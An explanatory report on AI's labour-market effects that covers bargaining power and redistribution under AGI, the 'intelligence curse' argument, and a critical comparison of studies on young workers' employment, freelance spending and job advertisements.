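On Marshall's sheep farm, losing several shepherds at once costs the farmer more than their combined wages. This gives workers power as a group, because employers can lose more from a strike than they save in wages. In the AGI economy, where output is the sum of what compute and labour each produce, that extra loss disappears. If labour's share of income is 1 per cent and half of all workers stop working, output falls by 0.5 per cent, the same amount employers save in wages.

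Restrepo thinks people would lose bargaining power and also the sense that others depend on them, which work has given them along with an income. If half of us stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but Restrepo writes that in a world with AGI "we would not be missed".

Most people would then need income besides what they earn from work. Owners of compute would receive nearly all the income, and many households own little capital of any kind. Lichtenberg reports an estimate by Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, that 40 per cent of Americans have no meaningful stake in capital markets. Restrepo mentions two remedies. Governments could tax the gains and pay everyone a universal income, or treat compute as a public resource, like land, and share out what it earns.

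Korinek also wants people to have an income that does not depend on a job, such as a universal basic income. Pensions, unemployment insurance and, in many countries, health cover now depend on work, so a fall in employment would weaken the safety net just when more people needed it. Governments would have to raise less revenue from wages and more from capital or from new kinds of value-added tax.

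Korinek describes the necessary transfer as "a small sliver" of the extra output. The earlier example of 100 workers shows when that is true. Paying each of them another $7,000 a month would take all of compute's income when compute does the work of 100 people, 11 per cent when it does the work of 900, and 1 per cent when it does the work of 9,900. Redistribution gets easier as the economy grows, but people may lose their jobs long before the transfer is a small share of compute's income.

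Redistribution between countries is harder still. A country that depends on exporting goods made with cheap labour could lose its main source of income while the profits from AI go elsewhere, and it cannot tax another country's data centres. Korinek notes that no established global institution could make transfers on the scale required. Korinek also worries that unemployment and concentrated wealth would weaken the democracy that redistribution within a country depends on.

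### Whether states would still invest in people

Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organisations, such as states and companies, look after ordinary people for two reasons: people produce taxes and profits, and they can threaten the organisation's hold on power by voting or revolting. A state funded by taxes on wages gains by building schools, because educated people earn more. If nearly all its revenue comes from AI companies, it no longer has that reason to build them.

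They base their argument on the "resource curse", the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to neglect their populations. They think AI would be worse than oil because it will not run out and keeps improving. Oil states still need people to run the army and the civil service, but AI could eventually replace those workers too. A state that taxed AI heavily to support its citizens might fall behind rivals that didn't.

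Drago and Laine use this argument to answer people who expect some jobs to survive because customers want a human. Parents may well want human teachers, but that preference does not create jobs if parents have no income and the government has no reason to fund schools. Likewise, the ceiling on wages is the most an employer would pay, and it does not guarantee that anyone can afford to hire.

Oil states have a more mixed record than the word "curse" suggests. Drago and Laine quote a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which had similar resource income per person and had each kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell from 263 to 109. Norway's oil fund holds more than $300,000 for each citizen. Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to democratic institutions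 that were already strong when it found oil, and Oman's welfare state to the ruler's fear of revolt. They doubt that such a fear would protect people from a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on the web forum LessWrong, one reader objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove anything about institutions. The authors replied by citing research by the political scientist Terry Lynn Karl, who argues that the source of a state's revenue shapes the state. Her research supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong the effect would be in a country that is already a rich democracy. Another reader thought economic pressure would act too slowly to matter much compared with AI-enabled coups or propaganda. The authors answered that coups get easier once people have lost their economic role.

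Pensioners are a better counterexample than Norway. They produce little that a state can tax, yet democracies spend heavily on them, partly because they vote and partly because everyone else expects to grow old. People without jobs could vote too, and in an AGI economy they might be the majority. But pensioners' votes now count in a system that also needs workers and soldiers, and nobody has seen a democracy that needs hardly anyone in either role. Thompson and colleagues suspect that the shareholders of AI companies could gain overwhelming political power, and might not even let workers earn what they add to output.

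Drago and Laine therefore want more than a basic income. They propose technology that makes people more productive instead of replacing them, wider control over AI, and stronger democratic institutions. In an earlier essay, *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Laine is concerned less with inequality than with a society in which those already in power can no longer be challenged. A generous government payment would not solve that problem if the recipients had no way to defend it.

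This is a reason to act while people's work still matters. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI tokens (the small pieces of text that language models process), argues that governments should pass the tax before they lose the incentive. The paper overstates its case by claiming that most citizens of oil states such as Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Norway is better evidence for acting early, since its institutions came before its oil. But a later government can repeal a tax. Giving people their own shares in compute might last longer, because the government would have to take away something they already owned.

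## Employment and pay in occupations exposed to AI

In 2026, most people in the occupations most exposed to AI still have their jobs and earn about what they did before. The clearest change is that US employers have been hiring fewer people in their early twenties for exposed work. Economists disagree about how much of this decline AI has caused.

### The 19 per cent gap

ADP runs payrolls for American firms that together employ more than 26 million people. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) uses a sample of ADP's records to track employment by age and occupation. An update in August 2026 extended the study to June 2026. The sample covers between 3.5 and 5 million people at a time, all of them full-time workers under 70 at firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021. Large firms and exposed occupations make up more of the sample than of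 the US economy.

Researchers sorted occupations into five groups using published ratings of how much of the work a language model could speed up. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment grew by about 6 per cent in the whole sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so there was no general loss of jobs.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, by contrast, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three. If employment in the most exposed groups had grown at the same rate as in the others, they would now have 1,100 young workers for every 1,000 they started with. They have 890, which is about 19 per cent fewer.

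Only 110 of those 210 are a fall from the 2022 level. The other 100 are growth in other occupations that the exposed ones did not share, so the figure does not mean that one young worker in five lost a job. The comparison can also count the same person twice, because a graduate who finds no opening in marketing and takes a warehouse job lowers the exposed total and raises the other. Employment for the whole age group fell by about 2 per cent, while employment in every older group grew. In the two most exposed groups of occupations, employment of people aged 35 to 49 rose by about 10 per cent.

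The gap has widened to 19 per cent, from 15 per cent in the data to July 2025. The headline figures in earlier versions of the study, 13 and then 16 per cent, came from a different method, which compares young workers in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm. In the latest data, that method gives a decline of about 7 per cent for the most exposed fifth of occupations and 11 per cent for the next fifth. Under the first version's stricter sample rules, the 7 per cent decline shrinks to 5 per cent and is no longer statistically significant. Part of the 19 per cent gap therefore seems to come from differences between firms. Firms with many young people in exposed jobs may have cut back on all hiring.

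The size of the fall in young workers' employment also depends on how the researchers handle missing job titles, which affect about 30 per cent of the records. Brynjolfsson and colleagues filled many of the gaps using the same worker's records from other months. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 12 per cent with this correction and by 8 per cent without it.

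### Fewer hires, similar pay

The gap came from a change in hiring, not from employers dismissing young people. Since 2022 the rate at which workers leave their jobs has dropped across the sample, and it dropped at least as much for young people in highly exposed work as for other young people. The change in hiring is what one would expect if many firms followed a rule like Shopify's, which requires managers to justify each new post.

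A cut in hiring shrinks the youngest age group first, even if employers cut equally at every level of seniority. *Looking for the Ladder* (Iscenko and Curto Millet, 2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical occupation that has the same number of people at every age from 22 to 65, where employers hire nobody for a year and dismiss nobody. A year later there are no 22-year-olds, and the 22–25 group has lost a quarter of its members. Older groups stay the same size because younger colleagues age into them. So a decline confined to the young does not prove that employers cut junior hiring more than senior hiring. In the paper's data on job advertisements, junior and senior vacancies in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

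Their example explains which workers a hiring slump affects, but not why hiring fell more in exposed occupations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also find a similar gap between exposed and less exposed occupations among workers aged 18 to 21 and in jobs that don't require a degree. In those groups, the two kinds of occupation are more alike in how much they depend on new hires, so ageing alone should not cause the gap.

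Pay has moved much less than employment. Base salaries followed similar paths across age groups and levels of exposure to AI, and starting pay for young recruits shows no obvious link with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime and shares, which matter most in some of the best-paid exposed jobs, so employers could have adjusted pay in ways the records would not show. Wages are also slow to fall. An employer who needs fewer report writers can more easily leave a post empty than offer the next recruit $5,000 instead of $6,000.

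There is some evidence of weaker pay for graduates. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026) used LinkedIn data to study graduates' first jobs. Graduates who entered more exposed occupations used to earn more than their peers, but this premium was about 70 per cent smaller for jobs that began after ChatGPT's release. The salaries are a data company's estimates, based on details such as job title, employer and location, so they are less reliable than ADP's records of actual base pay.

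### Handing work over or working with AI

If AI is behind the hiring gap, the gap should be wider where AI replaces work than where it helps people do it. Anthropic sorts conversations with Claude into "automative" ones, where the user hands over a task, and "augmentative" ones, where the user works with Claude to learn, check or improve something. Brynjolfsson and colleagues use the share of each type to estimate whether AI mainly replaces or complements workers in each occupation.

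Among 22–25-year-olds, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in automative AI use. The difference was about 4 points for workers aged 26 to 30 and close to zero for those over 50. Augmentative use had no clear relationship with employment among young workers, but each standard deviation increase was associated with about 2.4 points more growth for workers in their forties. Later releases of Anthropic's data give much the same results.

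This age pattern is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because it is hard to see why interest rates would harm young people mainly in occupations where users delegate whole tasks to Claude. Classifying occupations by how people use Claude is still only a rough guide to labour demand, since employers that use AI for first drafts can need more writers if lower prices increase sales of their reports enough.

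Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that young workers suffer more because of the kind of knowledge they bring. *Codified knowledge*, such as tax rules, is what people can learn from textbooks and written procedures. *Tacit knowledge*, such as knowing when a client is about to leave, comes from practice. Language models learn from text, so they should be better at replacing codified knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer.

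To test this, the researchers had a language model score 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on how much they rely on codified knowledge and on tacit knowledge. Employment of young workers grew more slowly in occupations that rely heavily on codified knowledge, while employment of experienced workers grew faster in those that rely on tacit knowledge. When the researchers control for the share of college graduates in each occupation, the pattern for tacit knowledge remains statistically significant, but the one for codified knowledge does not. If this explanation is right, the training problem described earlier is worse, because people acquire tacit knowledge by doing the jobs that employers have stopped filling.

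The decline is also steepest in the states where people use Claude most, at about 19 per cent for young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Those states may well also have more technology firms, so this is only weak support.

### A slump that began before ChatGPT

Iscenko and Curto Millet, who both work for Google, think the main cause was interest rates. They analysed more than 238 million US job advertisements from September 2019 to August 2025. Vacancies in the most exposed fifth of occupations peaked in March and April 2022, more than six months before ChatGPT came out, and fell sharply for the rest of the year. The Federal Reserve began its steepest series of rate rises in forty years that March. About 38 per cent of workers in the most exposed occupations, but under 2 per cent in the least exposed, are in information, finance or professional services, which Iscenko and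 Curto Millet consider especially sensitive to the cost of capital.

They also point out that nearly half the decline among young software engineers and customer-service workers had happened by June 2023. OpenAI did not launch its version of ChatGPT for large companies until that August. Few firms could have redesigned their work around a chatbot within six months, although some may have paused hiring to see what it could do.

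Frank and colleagues find similar timing in monthly unemployment-insurance claims from January 2015 to October 2025. They estimate the risk of unemployment by dividing claimants by the number of people employed in each broad group of occupations. This risk is usually 20 to 80 per cent lower in exposed occupations than in unexposed ones. The gap began to shrink in early 2022 and had disappeared in some later quarters, but the risk in exposed occupations did not keep rising after ChatGPT's release.

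The claims data are good evidence against a wave of layoffs but little evidence about the hiring gap, because graduates who have never had a job usually cannot claim unemployment benefits. Frank and colleagues therefore also followed graduates on LinkedIn. Months before ChatGPT's release, the classes of 2021 and 2022 were already taking a smaller share of highly exposed jobs than earlier classes had at the same stage. They were also short of well-paid jobs in general, which suggests a broad slump for graduates.

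Both sides have tried to adjust for interest rates, with opposite results. Frank and colleagues allowed for exposed occupations reacting more strongly to the Federal Reserve's rate, and the apparent effect of ChatGPT on unemployment risk disappeared. Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate for young workers changed only from 17.9 to 17.8 percentage points. Each method has a weakness that favours its own result. Rates rose just before AI spread and then stayed high, so Frank and colleagues' method, which follows the rate month by month, may attribute some of AI's effect to interest rates. The sensitivity scores that Brynjolfsson and colleagues used come from before 2020 and mostly reflect goods-producing industries, so they may miss how badly the 2022 rises hurt software companies.

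Other changes in 2022 affected office work. Technology firms were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. A US tax rule began requiring companies to spread the deduction for software developers' salaries over five years instead of taking it at once. These changes can't be the whole explanation, because the gap remains when Brynjolfsson and colleagues leave out technology firms or computer occupations.

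Relative to the least exposed occupations, employment of young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI rose by about 13 percentage points between 2018–19 and its peak in mid-2020. By November 2022 it was back where it started. A simple correction of the pandemic boom should have ended there, but relative employment kept declining for more than three years and fell by about another 17 points. The decline began too early for AI to have started it, and interest rates alone are a poor explanation for its length, because they levelled off and then fell while it continued.

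Job postings fluctuate too much from month to month to show how AI is affecting demand for workers in exposed occupations. Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026) put the gap in postings between the most and least exposed occupations at 40 per cent in July and 29 per cent in September, although AI did not become much less capable in between.

### The trouble with education

Adjusting for education weakens the payroll result most. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of college graduates, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths falls from 18 to 9 percentage points and is barely significant. In a larger sample of firms, which starts in 2021, the gap falls from 19 to 6 points and is not significant.

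Whether to make this adjustment depends on why graduates are struggling. If the pandemic damaged their education, or there are too many of them for the jobs available, the adjustment removes an effect unrelated to AI. But if AI is harming graduates because it can do what they learned at college, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers are looking for. The two explanations are hard to separate in the data, because graduates make up no more than 35 per cent of the workforce in any occupation in the least exposed fifth.

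Frank and colleagues used 3 million course syllabuses to identify the skills graduates had studied. After ChatGPT's release, those who had studied the skills most exposed to AI found their first jobs sooner, the opposite of what would be expected if AI had made their skills redundant. However, the difference is tiny, and students who choose such courses may differ in other ways. The syllabuses also date from 2017 or earlier, so they may not reflect what recent graduates studied.

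In a summary of their revised study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause of the gap.

### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

An exposure rating measures what AI could do in an occupation, whether or not anyone there uses it. A Danish study, *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, comes closer to measuring actual use. In late 2024, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 exposed occupations, including accountants, software developers, journalists and teachers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours up to December of that year.

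Chatbots were already common, and about 43 per cent of employers encouraged staff to use them. Where the employer also supplied a company chatbot and training, 93 per cent of workers had tried one at work and 28 per cent used one every day. Among users, 85 per cent spent the time they saved on other tasks, some of them new, such as detecting homework that pupils had written with AI.

Workers who used chatbots earned 4 to 9 per cent more than similar workers who did not, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed. Humlum and Vestergaard therefore compared how each group's earnings and hours changed after November 2022. The changes were practically identical, and the estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2 per cent in either direction. This was also true of people who said that AI saved them over an hour a day. Chatbot users changed occupation somewhat more often,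 and the earnings of those who moved grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other employed workers, but too few moved to affect the average.

Early-career employment has also fallen in several exposed occupations in Denmark. In the surveyed occupations, young workers' share of jobs fell by about 0.6 percentage points, from about 8 per cent. If AI were the direct cause, workplaces that encouraged chatbot use should have cut young staff more than others did, but they had not. The data allow adoption to explain at most 0.14 points of the fall, less than a quarter of the total.

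This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the slump, but a comparison between firms cannot detect a change that affects them all. Suppose every accountancy firm stops hiring trainees because it expects AI to do their work by 2028. Firms with and without chatbots then shrink together, and the measured effect is zero. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that this problem, which economists call the "missing intercept", is small. One of their reasons is that 99.5 per cent of workers who don't use chatbots say AI has not affected their pay. That is reassuring about people in work but is weak evidence about graduates whom nobody hired, because everyone in the survey had a job when the researchers drew the sample.

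The Danish records also stop at the end of 2024. Since then, AI agents have improved a great deal and the American gap has kept widening.

### What national surveys can detect

The US Census Bureau's large household survey mostly does not show the gap found in the ADP payroll data, so the ADP figures may not describe the whole country. In the ADP data, employment of young workers grew 13.2 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, it grew only 2.2 points less, which is not statistically different from zero.

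The two sources agree closely in professional services, information and finance, where the gap is 23 points in the payrolls and 21 in the survey. In education, health and public administration, however, exposed jobs grew 7 points less than unexposed ones in the payrolls but about 25 points more in the survey. Some of this difference comes from a change in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers, and without the weights the 25 points fall to 11. Hospitals, schools and public offices may also have hired young people whom other employers turned away. These employers account for 24 per cent of young workers in the survey but 16 per cent in the payroll sample.

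Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), two economists at Anthropic, used another household survey, the monthly one behind the official unemployment rate. In *Labor market impacts of AI*, they rated occupations' exposure to AI partly by how people actually use Claude, then compared the most exposed quarter with occupations that had no exposure. They found no systematic rise in unemployment since ChatGPT's release. According to the blog debugndiscover, the unemployment gap between the two groups changed by 0.20 percentage points, which is not statistically significant.

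Massenkoff and McCrory found signs of weaker hiring among people aged 22 to 25, with a relative decline of 14 per cent in new job starts in exposed occupations. The decline was only just statistically significant, and it could also reflect young people staying in their jobs or choosing other careers, or the survey misrecording some job moves. Still, the result agrees in direction with the payroll study, and the survey's sample was designed to represent the whole country.

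The Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, looked more broadly at whether the mix of occupations in the US economy was changing unusually fast. Its first report, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release and found a broadly stable labour market. According to a later evidence review for Brookings, the mix has changed about as fast as it did after commercial computers arrived in 1984 and the commercial internet in 1996, with no acceleration since ChatGPT.

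That rules out an upheaval, but the gap among young workers would barely show in such a broad measure. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the payroll sample, and 57 per cent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 held by young workers in those two groups is therefore about 1 per cent of all jobs in the sample.

### Why the studies reach different answers

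| Study | Country and data | Period | What it compares | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | US payroll records | November 2022 to June 2026 | Workers aged 22–25 in more and less exposed occupations | 19% gap in employment |
| Massenkoff and McCrory | US household survey | Before and after ChatGPT, published March 2026 | Most exposed occupations and those with no exposure | No clear rise in unemployment, 14% fewer job starts at ages 22–25 |
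| Budget Lab, as told by Brookings | US employment by occupation | 33 months after ChatGPT | The mix of occupations over time | Broad stability |
| Frank and colleagues | US unemployment-insurance claims | January 2015 to October 2025 | More and less exposed groups of occupations | Risk rose from early 2022, then levelled off |
| Iscenko and Curto Millet | US job advertisements | September 2019 to August 2025 | Vacancies by exposure and seniority | Peak in March–April 2022 |
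| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish survey and official records | Up to December 2024 | Workers and workplaces with and without chatbots | No effect above 2% on pay or hours |

Many of these results are compatible. Unemployment claims can stay flat while firms hire fewer graduates, because claims come from people who have lost a job, and these graduates were never hired. Older workers' employment can grow at the same time, and since there are many more of them, total employment barely changes. A sizeable drop in hiring at ages 22 to 25 will therefore hardly show in data on layoffs or on all ages combined.

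Five alternative exposure ratings in the payroll study all show employment of young workers falling by 10 to 13 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so the choice of rating makes little difference there. Whether a study measures exposure or adoption matters more. The American studies compare occupations, so their results include the effects of firms that stopped hiring in anticipation of AI, as well as anything else that affected office work. Humlum and Vestergaard compare adopters with non-adopters in the same occupation, which removes most of those other influences but also removes the effect of anticipation.

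The most plausible explanation is that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic boom started the decline, and that AI has contributed to it since, though nobody has measured its effect well. A better test would track individual firms' use of AI and the ages of their new hires through 2025 and 2026, when the tools could do far more than the chatbots covered by the Danish survey.

### More output from smaller payrolls

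In autumn 2026, Human Resources Director's *AI's productivity payoff is real but narrow* reported calculations by Eric Basmajian of EPB Research for the three US industries that use AI most: information, professional services and finance. Output per worker in these industries has grown by about 5 per cent a year since the end of 2022, compared with 2.2 per cent a year between 2005 and 2022. In the rest of the private economy, annual growth rose only from 0.9 to 1.4 per cent.

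The change is largest in the information industry, which includes software, telecoms and data processing. Human Resources Director calculates that the industry's output rose by 35 per cent between late 2022 and the second quarter of 2026, while payroll employment fell by 10 per cent. Output per job rose by half (1.35 ÷ 0.90 = 1.5), to about 19 per cent above its earlier trend. This figure is unrelated to the 19 per cent in the payroll study.

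Output per worker, like revenue per employee, can rise just because firms cut staff, so John Burn-Murdoch of the *Financial Times* is right to be wary of it. He notes that the upturn came in 2022, before today's AI agents, and that the rise barely shows up in Britain, Canada or continental Europe, where firms can buy the same AI. But job cuts explain less than half of the increase in the information industry, where output per job would have risen by 35 per cent without them. Some of that growth probably comes from selling AI and the computing it runs on, which need a lot of equipment and relatively few people. If so, the AI boom has raised the industry's output per worker whether or not AI has made its own staff more productive.

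Economists at Goldman Sachs found that US service industries that rely more on AI have had weaker employment growth and higher unemployment. This correlation does not establish the cause. The bank's Joseph Briggs estimated that employment in the most exposed industries had run about 10,000 jobs below its long-run trend over three months, and that hiring to build AI infrastructure roughly offset the shortfall.

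Briggs adds that firms have historically done much of their automating during downturns, when they are cutting staff anyway. A company that has only stopped hiring juniors while business is good may find in a recession that it can also manage without some of its experienced staff. The figures up to mid-2026 would show little sign of that, because total employment was still growing in those years.

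## Where buyers switch from people to AI

A firm's payment records can show it spending less on freelancers and more on AI. This is more direct evidence of replacement than employment figures for a whole occupation, which also reflect interest rates and other things that changed in 2022.

*Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses records from Ramp, which issues corporate cards and pays bills for thousands of US firms. Stevens is Ramp's director of applied sciences, and outsiders can't easily check the study because Ramp owns the data. The records run from the third quarter of 2021 to the third quarter of 2025 and cover firms that paid for freelance work in each of the first two quarters of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Stevens counted payments to seven online marketplaces, including Upwork and Fiverr, as freelance spending, and payments to OpenAI or Anthropic as AI spending. The AI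 figure leaves out Google, Meta and Microsoft because Stevens could not separate their AI products from the rest of their bills.

The marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while AI's share rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that used the marketplaces in spring 2022 spent nothing on them three years later, though some would have stopped anyway because their projects had ended.

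To isolate AI's effect, Stevens compared firms that had depended heavily on freelancers with firms that had hardly used them. The heavy users had more to gain from trying AI. By the third quarter of 2025, they had cut the freelance share of their spending by 15 percentage points more than the light users had, and raised the AI share by 0.8 points more. Stevens estimates that for each dollar they cut from freelancers, they spent 3 cents more on AI. The estimate for firms with the next-highest dependence was 30 cents, but it was statistically significant only in the last quarter. Stevens thinks the true figure is between the two.

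These numbers don't fully agree. Three cents on the dollar is a 33-fold saving, the figure in the paper's text is 20 to 25-fold, and 0.8 ÷ 15 gives about 5 cents, or 19-fold. The choice of firms is a bigger problem. Stevens describes the most dependent group as firms that put at least 75 per cent of their spending into freelance marketplaces in a single quarter. Such a firm will probably spend a smaller share on freelancers three years later even without AI, because a big project ends or the firm grows and buys other things. Stevens acknowledges that the group's freelance share was already falling before ChatGPT's release. The finding that these firms also bought more AI, and bought it sooner, is harder to explain away.

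### What three cents on the dollar would mean

If the estimate is right, a freelancer who charges $1,000 competes with $30 of AI, and no plausible discount will close that gap. Freelancers could then lose a lot of income while AI companies gained very little revenue, so that revenue would greatly understate the lost earnings.

Payment records can overstate what a firm saves by switching from freelancers to AI, because they leave out employees' time. Suppose a firm used to pay a freelancer $1,000 a month for product descriptions, and now an employee writes them in ten hours, at $40 an hour, with $30 of AI. The records show a saving of $970, but the employee's time costs $400, so the firm saves $570. The AI does only part of the work the freelancer did. Stevens notes that the records also leave out the engineers and computing a firm may need to run AI itself.

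Arrangements like this probably explain many of the cases, because AI agents could finish very few of the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects on their own in October 2025.

Most of the firms' AI spending must have been for something other than replacing freelancers, because AI's share of spending grew more than five times as much as the freelance share shrank. If every dollar spent on AI had displaced $33 of labour, the 2.85 per cent of spending that went to AI would have displaced freelance work worth 94 per cent of the firms' budgets, when they had been spending less than 1 per cent on it. The 3 cents includes only the extra AI that freelance-dependent firms bought, not any increase that all firms shared, even if some of that also replaced freelancers.

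Stevens does not claim that total demand for labour has fallen. Firms could be hiring people to set up and maintain AI systems faster than they are dropping freelancers.

### Which freelance work has declined

Stevens summarises the main results of other research on the marketplaces, where researchers can see jobs and earnings but not the firms behind them. Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found large falls in job postings for writing, coding and image creation. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024) found that freelancers in exposed occupations lost both work and income. Teutloff and colleagues (2025) found that demand for skills AI can replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20 to 50 per cent, while demand for machine-learning programming and chatbot development held steady or grew.

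Programmers therefore appear among both the losers and the winners, depending on what they program. Liu and colleagues (2025) found that ChatGPT helped freelancers move into programming from other kinds of work, so programmers may have to compete with newcomers who use AI as well as with AI itself.

Much of this work goes to people in poorer countries, who have competed on price. Latif (2026), in *AI-Driven Transformation of Platform Work*, studied freelancers in Nairobi, using a model of their tasks, a survey of 52 people and 20 follow-up interviews. The model covers writing, transcription, virtual assistance, and web and software development. It scores each field on disruption (how much AI changes the way people work) and vulnerability (the risk to their income). Disruption is high in all four fields, while vulnerability is lower and varies between them.

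One reason for the lower vulnerability is that freelancers do a lot of unpaid work, which AI can also speed up. Someone who earns $200 a week for 30 paid hours and spends another 10 looking for jobs and writing bids makes $5 an hour. If AI pushes their pay down to $180 but cuts the unpaid time to 6 hours, they still make $5 an hour. But every other freelancer can write bids faster too, and the workers in Nairobi did report stiffer competition. The survey is also tiny and, because it covers working freelancers, will tend to miss people who have already given up.

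### Why commissioned work is easy to replace

A client who hires a freelancer has usually already separated one task from the rest, written a brief and decided what the finished product looks like, which are steps AI has trouble with. Latif describes how platforms break traditional jobs into such tasks. The client can give the same brief to an AI system, compare the result with the freelancer's work from last month, and go back to the freelancer if the AI's work is bad.

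The saving is also immediate, whereas a firm that saves a salaried employee's time still pays the salary. When AI replaces a $150 commission, the firm saves $150 minus the cost of the AI and of checking its output. It doesn't have to give notice or pay severance, and no manager has to defend the cut, because no employee has lost a job.

Freelance markets are therefore useful for detecting replacement early, but they are a poor guide to how far it will go, because a salaried writer also knows the clients, remembers why last year's report was wrong and can take on other work when the drafting disappears. Employees may even benefit from freelancers' losses. If a firm's staff can produce illustrations or translations with AI, the firm has less reason to buy them from freelancers and perhaps more reason to keep its staff.

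Within a firm, AI can take over tasks without anyone losing a job. In a July 2026 survey by Epoch AI, one in five employed US adults said that AI now did a task that used to go to a coworker or contractor. These tasks could be small. If each one took an hour a week, AI would have replaced an average of 0.2 hours of work per employed adult, or 0.5% of a 40-hour week. The one-in-five figure also combines tasks taken from coworkers, who then have slightly less to do, with tasks taken from contractors, who lose a fee.

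Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that only 2 per cent of firms reported cutting employment because of AI. Yet employment tended to fall at firms that had deployed AI across business functions and invested in it operationally. Once the researchers controlled for those deployments, workers' use of AI for individual tasks was not linked to falling employment. Reorganising a whole function around AI probably affects jobs more than employees asking a chatbot instead of a colleague, although firms in trouble may also be the most eager to reorganise.

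### Fewer vacancies or different jobs

An employer can also respond to AI by advertising the same job with different duties. Figures by occupation don't show this, because a report writer who now mostly interviews clients is still counted as a report writer.

Wang, Wei and Wang (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand*, looked for this switch in a sample of 9.4 million US job advertisements, drawn from more than 188 million dated January 2021 to June 2025. They used a language model to list the tasks in each advertisement and assess which ones generative AI could make much faster without loss of quality. Each advertisement therefore has its own exposure score, and two jobs with the same title can have different scores.

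Average exposure can fall because firms advertise fewer exposed jobs or because they remove exposed tasks from the jobs they advertise. Here is a simple example with two occupations:

| | Share of advertisements before | Share after | Exposed tasks before | Exposed tasks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report writers | 50% | 40% | 80% | 70% |
| Site inspectors | 50% | 60% | 20% | 20% |

Average exposure falls from 50 to 40 per cent. The change in the mix of jobs alone would have lowered it by 6 points, and the change in the writers' duties alone by 5. Together they lower it by 10 points rather than 11, because firms rewrite only the advertisements they still post.

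In the real data, from the third quarter of 2023 onwards, the change in the mix of jobs explains 52 per cent of the fall in exposure and changed duties explain about 39 per cent. The rest comes from the two happening together. For senior jobs, the change in mix explains 71 per cent of the fall. Junior jobs changed in both ways, so a graduate may find fewer openings in some fields and unfamiliar duties in the openings that remain.

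Wang and colleagues calculate the 52 per cent from shares of vacancies, so it doesn't show that the number of vacancies fell. If the total in the example rose from 1,000 advertisements to 1,500, firms would be looking for 600 report writers instead of 500, and the calculation would give the same result.

It is also unclear how much of the change is due to AI. Average exposure rose until early 2022, fell through 2023 and has partly recovered since, although AI kept improving throughout. The slump in software and finance hiring would by itself have changed the mix of jobs advertised. Advertisements are also an imperfect record of work. Employers may now use AI to write them, which could change the wording without changing the job. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that AI may also lead employers to post more vacancies with less intention of filling them.

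### Firms that buy AI and hire more people

In Ramp's records, the firms that buy the most AI are growing, which suggests that buying AI doesn't usually mean replacing staff. Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026), in *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, linked the payments of 21,559 US firms to employment histories that Revelio Labs compiles from online profiles. Kharazian and Stevens work for Ramp, and Simon works for Revelio Labs.

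A firm counts as an adopter once it has spent at least $100 a month on AI for three months in a row. Heavy spenders, the third of adopters that spent the most per employee, averaged about $34 per employee a month. Light spenders, the other two-thirds, averaged about $3. Over the two years after adoption, headcount at heavy spenders was on average 10.2 per cent higher than at comparable firms that had not yet adopted. Entry-level headcount was 12 per cent higher, and even customer-service headcount was 6 per cent higher. Light spenders showed no detectable change in headcount.

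Kharazian and colleagues advise young people choosing between similar employers to pick the one that uses AI. That is a lot to rest on this evidence, because the adopters were different before they adopted:

| | Never adopted | Light spenders | Heavy spenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 15,926 | 3,969 | 1,664 |
| Average headcount | 104 | 193 | 27 |
| Median headcount growth in the previous year | 1.6% | 5.4% | 8.9% |
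| Average salary | $93,847 | $103,916 | $125,683 |
| In information, finance or professional services | 26% | 50% | 64% |

To account for this, Kharazian and colleagues compare each adopter with firms that adopted later and spent at a similar rate. That removes many of the differences between firms that buy AI and firms that don't, but not differences in timing. Suppose one start-up raises $10 million in March, then buys AI subscriptions and starts hiring in April. A similar start-up raises its money in October and does the same in November. In the months between, the first firm grows faster, and that growth appears in the comparison as an effect of AI.

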